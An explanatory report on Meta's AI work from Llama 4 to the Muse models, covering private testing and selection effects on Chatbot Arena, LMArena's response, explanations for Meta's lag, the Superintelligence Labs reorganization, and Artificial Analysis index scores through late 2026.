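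Developers could test unreleased models on the Arena under false names and see the results privately. To find out who was doing this, the researchers collected about 5,800 contests between January and March 2025 and recorded how the anonymous models answered questions about their identity. They traced 27 private models to Meta, all from March, the month before it released Llama 4. Google came next with 10. Another 16 Meta models appeared on the Arena's separate leaderboard for questions about images, for a total of 43. The researchers found no private models from academic labs.

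A developer that tests many versions and publishes only the best score can benefit from luck. To show this, Cohere entered the same small model twice without telling the Arena that the two were identical. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models between them. Given the margins of error, chance would produce a gap at least that large about a quarter of the time. Cohere also entered two slightly different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. Chance would rarely produce a 38-point gap, so voters probably preferred the higher-scoring version.

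Private testing also gives developers data, because visitors ask each model real questions. Cohere collected 5.9% of the Arena's questions when it had one private model and 19.4% when it had three. Those questions help a developer prepare for later ones, since 7.3% of the questions from December 2024 came up again word for word in January.

To estimate how much this data helps, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a model with 7 billion parameters, varying only the share of training data that came from the Arena. They tested the copies against Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult Arena questions on which another AI model picks the better answer. They also ran MMLU, the general-knowledge test.

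| Share of training data from the Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while general knowledge declined slightly. Nobody outside Meta knows whether the company trained Maverick on data from its private tests.

### How much luck 27 attempts can buy

Suppose Meta's 27 private models were equally good, and each measured rating had a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. That error is realistic, since the margins of error in Cohere's tests were about 20 points either way, or roughly two standard deviations. Some models would score too high because they happened to get generous voters, and others would score too low. The highest of 27 random draws from a bell curve is, on average, about 2.0 standard deviations above the mean, so the top-scoring model would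 be rated about 20 points too high by chance.

The first few attempts add the most to the expected excess, which is about 6 points for the better of two models, 15 for the best of ten, and 22 for the best of fifty.

An extra 20 points raises a model's expected win rate against an equal opponent from 50% to 53%. In Cohere's tests, neighboring models were about 4 points apart, so 20 points would have moved a model up about five places. The released Maverick ranked 30 places below the experimental one, which would be a gap of about 110 points at the same spacing. This is a rough estimate because models are not evenly spaced along a leaderboard, but luck would have to add several times 20 points to account for the gap. If the Arena used the ranking rule in Chiang and colleagues' paper, the released version's rank of 32nd also means that 31 models beat it by more than the margins of error.

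The style of the answers is even stronger evidence that Meta changed the model itself. The version on the leaderboard and the one Meta released were easy to tell apart in nearly every pair of answers. They would have written alike if Meta had simply picked whichever of 27 copies of one model scored highest by luck.

The 27 models may not have been equally good, though. Meta could have given each one a different style and kept the one voters liked best. Its higher rating would then reflect a real preference for its answers, and would last as more votes came in. Choosing a model this way could add far more than 20 points. Meta has not published the scores of its private models, so outsiders can't tell how much it gained. But this explanation fits Yann LeCun's later remark that the Llama 4 team had picked whichever model did better on each test.

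### The operators' reply

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* answers the paper point by point, and some of its objections are right. Singh and colleagues ran a simulation in which testing ten private models raised the best score by about 100 points. LMArena objected that this figure depended on how much the researchers assumed the models would vary, not on anything measured on the site. *The Leaderboard Illusion* also gives a figure of about 50 points for 20 models, which doesn't fit the first. For both to be true, the spread between models would have to be about 65 points for the first and 27 for the second.

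LMArena estimated that selection adds about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. That implies a standard deviation of about 5 points, so selecting from 27 models would add about 10 points. LMArena was also right that this advantage shrinks as new votes come in. If a model collects 2,000 votes before it is chosen and 2,000 afterward, and all count equally, it loses about half of the undeserved points.

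LMArena was also right that the training experiment doesn't show how much a model would gain on the Arena. The experiment doubled a model's win rate on ArenaHard, which has a fixed set of questions and no human voters. But ArenaHard results have a 98.6% correlation with Arena rankings, so the experiment is still reason to think that Arena data helps.

LMArena's reply is weaker on Cohere's identical models. LMArena said their scores had overlapping margins of error, so there was no evidence of a real difference. But Singh and colleagues were complaining that scores vary by chance and that a developer could hide the lower one, which can happen even if the models are identical.

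The two sides also disagreed about whether the Arena had favored large companies. LMArena said that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any developer could enter as many of these models as the site had room for, and that it had helped Cohere test nine in 2025. Yet it promised to state that everyone could test several versions, which suggests that the old policy had not made this clear. If so, the policy would have favored companies that knew they could do this, even though it applied to everyone.

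LMArena did not dispute that it had stopped showing many models without announcing it. Singh and colleagues counted 205 such models, while LMArena's official list of removed models had 47. Removing models can distort the ranking because visitors' questions change over time. A model removed early keeps a rating based on old questions, and that rating still affects the ratings of the models it was compared with.

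The most serious remaining criticism concerns the model Meta entered. LMArena argued that private testing helps developers find their best model, as a good benchmark should. This defense is reasonable if the developer then releases that model. LMArena also said it had always published results only for publicly available models, which is hard to reconcile with the experimental Maverick's second place.

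### What the Arena has changed

LMArena first addressed the complaints about openness. In its *Chatbot Arena Policy*, it promised to publish a list of retired models from June 15, 2025, and to release all votes behind the leaderboard from July 1, so that anyone could recalculate it. That July, the site also began giving less weight to pairings that appear often, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*. This widened the margins of error and produced more ties.

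In September 2025 the Arena began marking the scores of models that developers had tested anonymously as "preliminary" until enough people had voted on them after release. This rule targets the selection effect directly and goes further than the operators' first proposal, which covered only developers that tested more than ten models at once. The same month, the operators added a filter to remove votes from people who seemed to be voting arbitrarily.

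By April 2026, Arena had a rule to prevent a repeat of the Maverick episode. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) requires developers to confirm in writing that a model listed shortly before its release is identical to the one they will release. If the two turn out to differ, Arena removes the model from the leaderboard until it has retested it.

Since June 2026 the site has also ranked agents by how they do in real work, using signs such as whether users download the files an agent makes or have to correct it. A friendly tone should help less in this ranking than in one based on short chats.

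Arena did not adopt the two strictest recommendations from Singh and colleagues, to publish every private score and to limit each developer to about three private models at a time. Under Arena's policy as of late October 2026, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, developers can still test several versions, withdraw them, and receive the conversations. A company can therefore use private tests to learn what voters like, as long as the public can use the version that ends up on the leaderboard. The company can still tune that version to please voters, and people have complained of something similar with Muse Wonder.

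## Why had Meta fallen behind, and what did it change?

The leaderboard episode made Llama 4's reception worse, but Meta would have been behind anyway. In mid-2025 it had no reasoning model and was about to abandon Behemoth. A year earlier, Llama 3.1 had trailed the best closed models by only a month or two on most tests. A good explanation should therefore include something that got worse during that year or an earlier mistake whose effects took time to appear, and several popular explanations include neither.

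### Did the metaverse use up the money?

eWEEK's *Meta Looks to Pivot From Metaverse to AI* (2025) called the metaverse "a costly distraction from the real revolution in AI". The sums were large enough to make this plausible. In 2023 Reality Labs' loss equaled 57% of Meta's capital expenditure, which was $28.1 billion. By 2025 capital expenditure had grown to $72.2 billion, and the loss equaled 27% of it. On Meta's forecasts, the figure for 2026 will be about 13%.

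The comparison is rough because Meta's capital expenditure also pays for the servers that rank posts and ads, and Reality Labs spends mostly on staff, research and devices. Still, canceling Reality Labs in 2023 would have freed enough money to buy many chips.

Meta already had many chips, though, because of an earlier shortage. As Zuckerberg explained in Patel's April 2024 interview *Mark Zuckerberg*, Meta was trying to catch up with TikTok in 2022 by promoting Reels, its short videos. Until then, its systems had picked each person's posts from the few thousand published by their friends and the pages they followed. Now they had to choose from hundreds of millions of posts by strangers, which took far more computation, and a lack of graphics chips slowed Meta down.

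Zuckerberg decided never to be in that position again. He ordered enough chips for Reels and the feeds, then doubled the order for a future use he couldn't yet name, a decision he said "came from being behind." He guessed that the use would involve training large models, probably to recommend content. When ChatGPT made language models urgent, Meta had spare chips for training Llama.

Meta expected to have 350,000 of these chips by the end of 2024. It had built two clusters of 22,000 to 24,000 chips each for its largest models, together about 13% of that total. Much of the rest ranked videos and posts or ran finished models for users. Any competition Llama faced for chips came from Instagram and Facebook, which earned the money, not from the headsets.

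The timing is also wrong. Reality Labs lost more in 2024, when Llama 3.1 nearly caught the leaders, than in any earlier year.

The claim that the metaverse took up managers' attention is harder to dismiss. Andrew Bosworth gave it some support in Kantrowitz (2026), *Meta’s Path To AI Relevance, According To Meta CTO Andrew Bosworth*. He said that until Llama 4 failed, Meta had thought of AI as "one of our bets", and "we weren't focused enough on it." Bosworth had run Reality Labs for years, so he had little reason to volunteer this. But he didn't say that the metaverse in particular had crowded out AI, and Meta's managers also had several big apps to run.

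### The researchers who left

By May 2025 Meta had lost 11 of the 14 researchers credited in the first Llama paper, according to Johnivan's *Will Meta's Retention Issues Put Its Llama AI in Jeopardy?* (2025). Five ended up at Mistral, a French company founded by the former Meta researchers Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix. Its open-weight models compete with Llama. Maginative's *Meta Splits AI Division to Speed Up Product Rollouts Amid Talent Exodus* reported that others went to Anthropic, Cohere and Thinking Machines Lab. Joelle Pineau, the head of FAIR, announced her departure in April, the month Meta released Llama 4.

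Replacing them was difficult. Meta had laid off about 3,600 people earlier in 2025, roughly 5% of its workforce, and one AI researcher told Fortune (2025) that people no longer trusted the company.

These departures must have hurt Meta, but many of them came too early to explain the lag on their own. Lample and Lacroix started Mistral in the spring of 2023, a year before Llama 3. Most of the people who wrote the first Llama paper also did not build the later models. The Pragmatic Engineer notes that a separate group, the GenAI product organization, built Llama 2 and everything after it. Meta therefore made its best-received models after its original team had begun to leave.

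People also leave laboratories that are already doing badly, so some of the departures in 2025 were probably a result of Meta's problems.

### Research and products

After ChatGPT came out, Meta set up GenAI alongside FAIR. Zuckerberg told Patel that FAIR was a research group whose discoveries would improve everything Meta did, while GenAI would build leading models and put them into products. The focus on products led GenAI to underestimate the value of training on code. It gave programming a low priority in Llama 2 because it expected few people to ask for code in WhatsApp. It then found that training on code also made a model more rigorous on other subjects, and used much more code to train Llama 3.

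Bosworth gives a similar explanation for Llama 4's failure. He told Kantrowitz that in a healthy lab, some people improve the current model while others look for entirely new methods. To make Llama 3 as good as possible, Meta brought forward its research into new methods and used it all up. In his words, it had "unwittingly killed the pipeline". Llama 3 was a success, but Meta then had nothing new to put into Llama 4 and was behind on both reasoning and mixture-of-experts models.

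This explanation fits the timing better than the others because it predicts a good model followed by a bad one. It also fits Llama 4's late move to mixture of experts and its lack of a reasoning model. *Meta's Complicated AI Context* (Siegler, 2026) also names mixture of experts as the technique that let competitors pass Meta, and treats the leaderboard affair as a symptom.

Yann LeCun's account differs from Bosworth's claim that Meta had stopped exploring. He told the Financial Times that the researchers had plenty of new ideas, but that the product teams chose what was "essentially safe and proven", in the words of The Decoder's summary. Each account reflects well on the man giving it, but both could be largely true if FAIR was exploring things that GenAI couldn't use. LeCun's favorite project, V-JEPA, learns from video how the physical world behaves, and it would have done little for Llama's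 programming scores.

In April 2024, five months before OpenAI released its first reasoning model and a year before Llama 4, Zuckerberg told Patel that if someone else solved reasoning while Meta had only a basic chatbot, "then our product is lame". He saw the danger, but Meta failed to act on it in time, which suggests a problem with how the company turned priorities into research.

If this diagnosis is right, Meta moved further in the wrong direction in May 2025. To release products faster, it split GenAI into one team for products and another for the underlying models. FAIR stayed separate from both.

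### Did LeCun hold Meta back?

LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist and the best-known critic of large language models (LLMs), the technology the company was betting on. "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs," he said in 2025 (Fortune, 2025). He argues that they learn to predict text without understanding the world it describes. People understandably suspected that a lab with him as chief scientist would be half-hearted about language models.

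But LeCun had stopped running FAIR in 2018, and he had almost nothing to do with Llama after the first version. GenAI didn't need his permission to train models. Zuckerberg plainly didn't share LeCun's doubts, since Meta used more computation on Llama 3.1 405B than on any of its earlier models.

His views may have hurt recruiting somewhat, since a researcher who believes in language models might hesitate to join a company whose most famous scientist calls them a dead end. His views may also have affected what FAIR chose to study. Both effects are plausible but small, and neither suddenly got worse between July 2024 and April 2025.

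Meta could have fallen behind OpenAI in language models, and could catch up again, whether or not LeCun is right that such models won't lead to human-level AI.

### Deadlines

According to Windows Central, LeCun instead blamed Llama 4's failure on Zuckerberg, who had pushed the division to develop AI too fast. That pressure would also explain why the product teams avoided risky ideas, since people under pressure tend to choose methods they know will work.

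Llama 4's weekend launch did look rushed. But Meta had reportedly postponed it several times already, and extra months didn't rescue Behemoth either.

Every leading developer also works under pressure, and Meta's managers were surely impatient for Llama 3 as well. Deadlines may have made a weak model look worse at release, but they are a less convincing explanation for why it was weak, unless the pressure began a year or more earlier, when Meta was deciding what to research.

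### Hiring Alexandr Wang

Soon after the Llama 4 release, Zuckerberg began asking people for advice, including Alexandr Wang, the 28-year-old head of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data for AI developers. Witman (2026) reports in *A 44-minute call and a memo* that Wang was in a staff meeting when he received a WhatsApp message asking whether he had time for a call. He and Zuckerberg talked for about 44 minutes, and two days later Wang sent him a long memo on what he would do in Zuckerberg's place.

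He first said that Meta needed very good people, but not many of them. He also recommended being willing to start from scratch. Zuckerberg was unhappy with the direction of Llama 4 and ready to rebuild the team, but he needed someone who could persuade top researchers to leave their labs.

In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for a 49% non-voting stake in Scale AI, valuing the company at about $29 billion, and Wang became Meta's first chief AI officer. The deal took five or six weeks, according to an interview with Wang published in Chinese in 虎嗅网's *Meta首席AI官Alexandr Wang披露Muse内幕* (2026). Meta was then awaiting the verdict in a federal antitrust case over Instagram and WhatsApp, so it had good reason to avoid taking formal control of another company.

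Meta paid $14.3 billion for a large share in Scale, which supplied training data but had no leading language model. It also got Scale's chief executive, Wang, who had worked with most of the important labs. The price is hard to justify unless one believes that Wang could recruit and organize a team that nobody already at Meta could.

Wang was a strange choice in one respect, because he had never been a researcher. LeCun told the Financial Times that Wang was "inexperienced" and didn't know what would attract or repel researchers, though he added that Wang learned fast. The Financial Times article *Inside Alexandr Wang's bid to revive Meta's AI edge*, published on the paper's Chinese site, FT中文网, has a kinder assessment from Russ Salakhutdinov, who used to be a vice-president for AI research at Meta. He said Wang was aware of the gaps in his own knowledge and was "willing to listen".

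### A hundred million dollars a person

Zuckerberg and Wang then tried to recruit researchers from other labs. The Decoder put the highest offers at around $100 million, and Fortune reported that some packages reached hundreds of millions including shares. These are reported offers, and such packages usually pay out over several years, so they don't show what anyone actually received. Zuckerberg did much of the recruiting himself and even delivered soup to candidates, a story that came up in Wang's first interview since joining Meta, on Core Memory's *Meta's AI Chief On AI Beef, New Models And Life With Zuck* (2026).

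The offers look less absurd next to the cost of the equipment. A hundred researchers at $100 million each would cost $10 billion, and Meta certainly paid less than that, since most hires got smaller offers. Meta expects to spend about $140 billion on long-lived assets in 2026. If a better team made that equipment 10% more useful, the team would earn back its pay within a year.

TBPN Digest's *Will Brown breaks down Meta's AI talent raid* (2025) summarizes a June 2025 conversation in which the researcher Will Brown said that Meta was looking for roughly 20 senior people who had taken a model from first experiments to release. FAIR had many distinguished scientists, but its work was sheltered from product schedules, and few of them had that experience.

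Zuckerberg also tried to buy entire companies. He approached Safe Superintelligence, whose co-founder Ilya Sutskever had been OpenAI's chief scientist, but Sutskever refused to sell. Meta later hired the company's chief executive, Daniel Gross. Talks with Thinking Machines Lab and the AI search company Perplexity broke down over price and strategy.

### Meta Superintelligence Labs

Zuckerberg announced Meta Superintelligence Labs on June 30, 2025. In *Mark Zuckerberg overhauled Meta's entire AI org in a risky, multibillion-dollar bet*, Goldman (2025) saw the lab as a bet that unlimited capital, talent and computing power would guarantee victory. Wang took charge of the new division, and Nat Friedman, a former GitHub chief executive, ran its products. In a memo to staff, Zuckerberg named 11 recruits.

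In August Meta divided the new organization into four groups:

- TBD Lab, under Wang, trains the large language models. (The name stands for "to be determined".)
- FAIR continues with longer-term research.
- Products and Applied Research, under Friedman, turns the models into things people can use.
- MSL Infra builds the computing systems that the other groups need.

This was Meta's fourth overhaul of its AI work in six months, according to *Zuckerberg’s AI hires disrupt Meta with swift exits and threats to leave*. Mimansa Jaiswal, a research scientist at Meta, joked, "One more reorg and everything will be fixed." Some new hires were already leaving or threatening to. Ruoming Pang, who had come from Apple, left for OpenAI after seven months.

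The main change was TBD Lab. About 100 researchers worked there in mid-2026, in a part of Meta's headquarters that other employees couldn't enter without a special badge, FT中文网 reported. Wang and Zuckerberg both had offices inside. By October, more than 200 researchers reported directly to Wang, according to 虎嗅网, far too many for him to supervise closely. Wang compares research to digging for diamonds, where a few finds are worth more than everything else together, and he deliberately had so many people report to him so that they would choose for themselves what to work on.

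The arrangement also gave Wang enough independence to get his way in an old argument about priorities. In meetings with other executives, he wanted to focus on building better models first, while some of them wanted to release AI products sooner.

In October 2025 Meta cut about 600 jobs from its roughly 3,000-person AI division, but none from TBD Lab. Laying off AI staff during a hiring spree followed from the argument in Wang's memo that a small team of exceptional people would outperform a large one. The same month, Vishal Shah, who had run the metaverse work, moved to AI products under Friedman.

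LeCun left in November. He had reported to the chief product officer, Chris Cox, until the reorganization put him under Wang, according to *The rise of Yann LeCun, the 65-year-old NYU professor* (Smith, 2025). LeCun said it had become "politically difficult" to stay, and that the new recruits were "completely LLM-pilled". He raised $1 billion for a new company, AMI Labs, and took its founding team "almost entirely from Meta's AI research organisation", The Next Web (2026) reported. Meta had hired the people it wanted for language models but lost many of those best placed to find an alternative, which will be a serious loss if LeCun is right that one is needed.

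### Prometheus

Wang's researchers also needed somewhere to train their models. In July 2025 Zuckerberg announced Prometheus, a one-gigawatt data center in Ohio that Meta planned to open in 2026. One gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor.

One of Meta's 24,000-chip clusters from 2024 would draw about 35 megawatts, assuming 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and networking. Prometheus would have nearly 30 times as much power. Meta was in such a hurry for capacity that it put some servers in tents, which Zuckerberg discussed in The Information's interview *Inside Zuckerberg’s AI Playbook* (2025). By October 2026, Meta was expanding its AI infrastructure to more than five gigawatts in total.

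### A bad first half of 2026

Muse Spark came out in April 2026, nine months after the division was founded. It was a respectable model, but not a completely fresh start. TBD Lab had trouble writing new software for training models and reused some code and data from Llama 4, according to FT中文网. It also used other developers' open models in training, including Chinese ones. Wang annoyed people who had worked on Llama by saying that Muse Spark had been developed "from scratch".

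Wang admitted that the model was weak at programming. Several employees said that colleagues who tested it for software work still preferred Anthropic's Claude. Meta then repeatedly delayed opening the model to outside developers, who had to wait until July for version 1.1.

Meanwhile, Meta was reorganizing the rest of the company around AI. It laid off staff to help pay for the data centers and moved thousands of others into AI work. It also planned to record how employees used their computers and train models on the recordings, but withdrew part of the plan after employees protested. In June Zuckerberg admitted that Meta had made mistakes in moving so many people, according to iTech Post's *Mark Zuckerberg Admits Meta Made Mistakes During Major AI Transformation and Restructuring* (2026).

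Meta's attempt to buy an agent had gone wrong too. It had agreed to pay $2 billion for Manus, a start-up with Chinese roots that makes an AI agent for general tasks, but China blocked the deal. By late August the two companies were separating their operations and negotiating for Meta to sell Manus back. Siegler wondered whether Meta had controlled Manus for long enough to copy what it needed. Wang, however, traces Meta's own agent to OpenClaw, an independent agent that became popular early in the year. He and Friedman had spent weeks playing with it, and their team built a first prototype in February.

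In July, Zuckerberg told staff that progress on agents had not accelerated as he had expected and that the company's bets had not yet succeeded, according to *Zuckerberg admits Meta spent $200B on AI without knowing it would work* (Dina, 2026). At the end of that month, *Mark Zuckerberg’s Pivot to AI Is Blowing Up in His Face Spectacularly* (Tangermann, 2026) said that Meta had "almost nothing to show" for its spending. Meta released Muse Wonder ten weeks later.

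Tangermann's judgment was reasonable given the models Meta had released, but part of the evidence was misleading. The article said Superintelligence Labs had become a "soul-crushing gulag". In Kantrowitz's interview, the gulag remark refers to the applied AI team, which is part of an organization Bosworth runs. The people on that team may well have been miserable, but they weren't training Meta's best models. Morale across a company of tens of thousands is weak evidence of the prospects of a group of 100 working behind a locked door.

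### Committing the money first

On the day Muse Wonder came out, Zuckerberg and Wang talked about their earlier doubts on the podcast Cheeky Pint (2026, *Muse Wonder*). Zuckerberg said that at the end of 2025 Meta was about to commit "like $100 billion, $200 billion" to infrastructure even though "we haven't seen the models yet". He had asked Wang whether he was sure it would work, and Wang recalled that it wasn't clear at all.

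Susan Li, Meta's finance chief, took Wang aside "many times" at a gathering of executives in Hawaii, Witman reported. Wang said she told him that everything would be fine if the model was good, but that a bad one would be "very, very bad in financial terms".

Zuckerberg was speaking loosely. Dina points out that the figure appears in no filing, and such a wide range suggests he didn't have a particular contract in mind. He was also telling the story after it had turned out well. Nobody would have heard this version if Wonder had flopped, and people often enjoy describing how risky a successful gamble was.

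The basic claim is credible, though, because data centers take longer to build than models take to train. A company that waits for a good model before ordering chips won't have the chips to run it. Zuckerberg made a similar decision in 2022, when he doubled the chip order without knowing what he would use the extra chips for. The second order was far larger, but this time he knew what he wanted the chips to do.

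### What the recovery suggests about the causes

Meta's recovery offers another test of the explanations. If the company caught up without fixing a supposed cause, that cause probably wasn't decisive.

The metaverse's cost does not explain Meta's lag well, because Reality Labs will lose about as much in 2026 as it did in 2025, and Meta's models improved anyway. Zuckerberg's attention did change. Bosworth says Zuckerberg went into "founder mode" after Llama 4 and personally pursued the researchers and computing power the company needed. The metaverse could have kept him from doing so earlier, but there is little direct evidence that it did.

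LeCun's doubts about language models don't explain why Meta fell behind any better. The models improved after he left, but TBD Lab had already taken them over while he was still at Meta. He had no authority over Llama, so his departure can't have made much difference to its successor.

Pressure alone doesn't explain why Meta fell behind, because it also recovered under heavy pressure, with a finance chief telling Wang's team that the model had to work. But pressure to make something good is easier to work with than pressure to release it by April, and Meta seems to have become more willing to miss a date. It kept developers waiting for Muse Spark, and it spent seven months making its agent reliable after building the prototype in a week or two.

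The best-supported explanation is that Meta had neglected the research needed for its next models and had too few people who knew how to do it. It addressed both problems at once by hiring researchers who had already built frontier models elsewhere, putting them in one group to train new ones, and protecting that group from the product teams. The reuse of Llama 4's code and data also supports this explanation. Much of what the old organization had built was usable, so what it had lacked was probably ideas and judgment about what to try next.

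This is still a single case in which many things changed together, and the rise in spending is the biggest complication. Meta's capital expenditure rose from $39.2 billion in 2024 to $72.2 billion in 2025, and will nearly double again in 2026. The old GenAI team might also have recovered with that much equipment. There is some reason to doubt it, since DeepSeek had beaten the team's largest Llama 3.1 model on most tests with far less computation. But that team never got another chance, and the new one could also learn from a year of other companies' published models that did not exist when Meta was planning Llama 4.

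## How good are Meta's models now?

Meta Superintelligence Labs released seven closed language models between April and November 2026. In October the strongest, Muse Wonder Full, shared second place on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. By late November Meta was fourth among developers at best, because Artificial Analysis had changed its tests and three rivals had released better models.

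### What the index measures

The index is a weighted average of results on tests that Artificial Analysis runs itself, under the same conditions for every model. Version 5, released on October 27, 2026, has nine tests in four equally weighted groups: knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge. The table shows the best scores that Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that day.

| Test | Weight | What the model has to do | Private questions or answers? | Best score |
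|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | 15% | Produce reports and other files for simulated business projects | Yes | Claude Sonnet 5.5, rating of 1812 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | Change real open-source software well enough for its maintainer to accept | Yes | Claude Opus 5.5, 46% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 15% | Carry out scientific research tasks by typing commands | No | GPT-6 Astra, 63% |
| AA-Omniscience | 15% | Answer factual questions, or admit not knowing | Yes | Claude Opus 5.5, 48 |
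| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% | Complete computing tasks by typing commands | No | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 67% |
| CritPt v2 | 10% | Solve research-level physics problems | Yes | GPT-6 Astra, 72% |
| HLE-Diamond | 10% | Answer expert questions from many fields | No | Claude Opus 5.5, 68% |
| AutomationBench-AA | 5% | Do office work across simulated apps such as Gmail and Slack | Yes | Gemini 4 Argon, 78% |
| GDP.pdf | 5% | Answer professional questions about long documents | No | Muse Wonder Full, 33% |

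In AA-Briefcase, an agent gets a task and a folder of spreadsheets, emails and interview transcripts. It can take up to 500 steps on a computer with no internet connection before handing in its files. Other AI models check the files against a list of requirements and compare them with rival models' work. The result is a chess-style rating, like those on Chatbot Arena. Artificial Analysis converts it to a fraction by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000, so 100 more rating points add 0.75 points to the index.

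AA-Omniscience rewards caution as well as knowledge. A third of its weight depends on the hallucination rate, which is how often a model guesses when it can't answer correctly. Between the first Muse Spark and version 1.2, this rate fell from 73% to 28%, while the share of questions answered correctly fell from 45% to 38%. Under the weights in version 5 of the index, these changes would raise a model's score by about 1.5 points, although the model knows no more than before. The gain is fair, since admitting ignorance is more useful than making up an answer.

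The index mostly uses English text. Artificial Analysis separately tests other languages, speech and visual reasoning, which matter a great deal to Meta because it sells camera glasses and has users worldwide.

Most of the scores also come from a model's highest effort setting, at which it reasons longest. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 at maximum effort and 35 at low effort, which cost a tenth as much. People using a quick, free assistant may therefore get something much weaker than what was tested.

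### From Spark to Ember

| Model | Release in 2026 | Index version | Score | Position on release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | April 8 | 4 | 52 | Fourth, behind Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | July 9 | 4.1 | 51 | Seventh at best; Claude Fable 5 had 60 and GPT-5.6 Sol 59 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | August 5 | 4.1 | 54 | Eighth at best; Claude Opus 5 had 61 and Claude Fable 5 had 60 |
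| Muse Spark 1.3 | September 2 | 4.1.1 | 62 | Joint third; Claude Fable 5.1 had 66 and Claude Opus 5 had 63 |
| Muse Wonder | October 12 | 4.3 | 52 | Behind Claude Opus 5.5 (58), Claude Sonnet 5.5 (56) and GPT-6 Astra (53) |
| Muse Wonder Full | October 12 | 4.3 | 56 | Joint second, behind Claude Opus 5.5 (58) |
| Muse Ember | November 9 | 5 | 36 | Far from the top, level with the small Claude Haiku 5.5 |

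**Muse Spark** reasoned before answering, which no released Llama 4 model did. It accepted text, images and speech, according to *Life After Llama*. People could use it in Meta's AI assistant, and Meta had begun adding it to Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Developers couldn't yet buy access, so it had no price. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark* (2026) ranked it second of all models at answering questions about images, but found that its performance as an agent didn't stand out.

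**Muse Spark 1.1** was the first model Meta sold directly to developers. It cost $1.25 per million input tokens and $4.25 per million output tokens, and could take in a million tokens at once, four times as many as before. Meta claimed that it surpassed earlier products from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google (Weiss, 2026, *Meta releases latest update of AI model Muse Spark*). Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.1* (2026) rated it level with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which was at least three months older, but nine points behind the leading model.

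The next two versions kept the same prices and improved mainly as agents. **Muse Spark 1.2** came fifth on a test of professional tasks such as preparing presentations, according to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.2* (2026). **Muse Spark 1.3** then scored 52% on a test of using software tools in banking, the highest of any model. But that score and its 62 on the index came from a maximum-effort setting that only Meta's partners could use. The version on sale scored 61 on the index, level with GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3* (2026). Alexandr Wang called the model "very competitive with frontier models" in Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026), which was accurate at the time.

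**Muse Wonder** and **Muse Wonder Full** were the first publicly released models trained at Meta's Prometheus data center. Meta advertised Active Memory, which keeps important facts about a user from one conversation to the next, and Active Focus, which keeps an agent working toward its goal when its first approach fails. Meta's examples in *Introducing Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full* include dealing with an insurance claim and making sense of a lease.

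Wonder costs developers $4 per million input tokens, more than three times the price of Spark. Wonder Full comes only with a Muse Code subscription. Meta planned to put Wonder into its Muse assistant, starting with paying subscribers, so the billions of people who use Meta's apps did not get its best model on release.

Muse Spark Open, the open-weight version of Spark 1.2, runs on two Mac Studio computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each, according to Meta. Its 816 billion parameters would fit in that memory at one byte each. Generating a token requires reading only the 42 billion active parameters, so the Mac's memory speed would allow up to about 30 tokens a second. The two computers are very expensive, however.

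**Muse Ember** is small and cheap, at $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens. Meta's *Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model* (2026) describes it as suited to work that agents repeat all day, such as extracting data from documents. Developers can use it through Meta's paid API or in Muse Code.

### Why the scores seem to fall

Spark 1.3 scored 62 in September, Wonder scored 52 in October, and an article in November gave Wonder 44. These numbers look like a steep decline, but they come from versions 4.1.1, 4.3 and 5 of the index, and each version uses a different mix of tests. The same model can get very different scores on two versions:

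| Model | Earlier score | Later score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 50 (2025 version) | 18 (version 4) |
| Muse Spark | 52 (version 4) | 43 (version 4.1) |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 54 (version 4.1) | 57 (version 4.1.1) |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 62 (version 4.1.1) | 37 (apparently version 5) |
| GLM-5.3 | 60 (version 4.1.1) | 32 (version 5) |
| Muse Wonder | 52 (version 4.3) | 44 (version 5) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53 (version 4.3) | 57 (version 5) |
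| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 (version 4.3) | 58 (version 5) |

A later Artificial Analysis page, *Muse Spark 1.3*, gives that model a score of 37, so Wonder scores seven points higher than Spark 1.3 on the newest tests. Meta's models improved between September and October.

Artificial Analysis keeps changing its index because tests become less useful over time. In June it gave more weight to tasks done by AI agents (Artificial Analysis, 2026). In August it upgraded the AI models that grade the answers, which raised scores slightly (Artificial Analysis, 2026). In September it dropped GPQA Diamond, the science test on which Llama 4 had done well, because the best models were answering nearly all the questions correctly (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The same update doubled the weight of private tests to 40% to make the index harder to game, and version 5 raised it to 60%.

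### Where Meta stands

Meta's Wonder Full scored 56, two points behind Claude Opus 5.5 and three ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI* (Chen, 2026). This was the closest Meta came to the leader that year, and it held that position for about two weeks.

On version 5, models from Anthropic and OpenAI took the first five places. Google's Gemini 4 Argon came sixth with 50, so Wonder Full can't have scored more than that. GPT-6 Astra scored 57. Wonder Full had gone from three points ahead of Astra to at least seven behind, although neither company had released a new version. A swing of at least ten points from a change of tests is a good reason not to take small differences on this index seriously.

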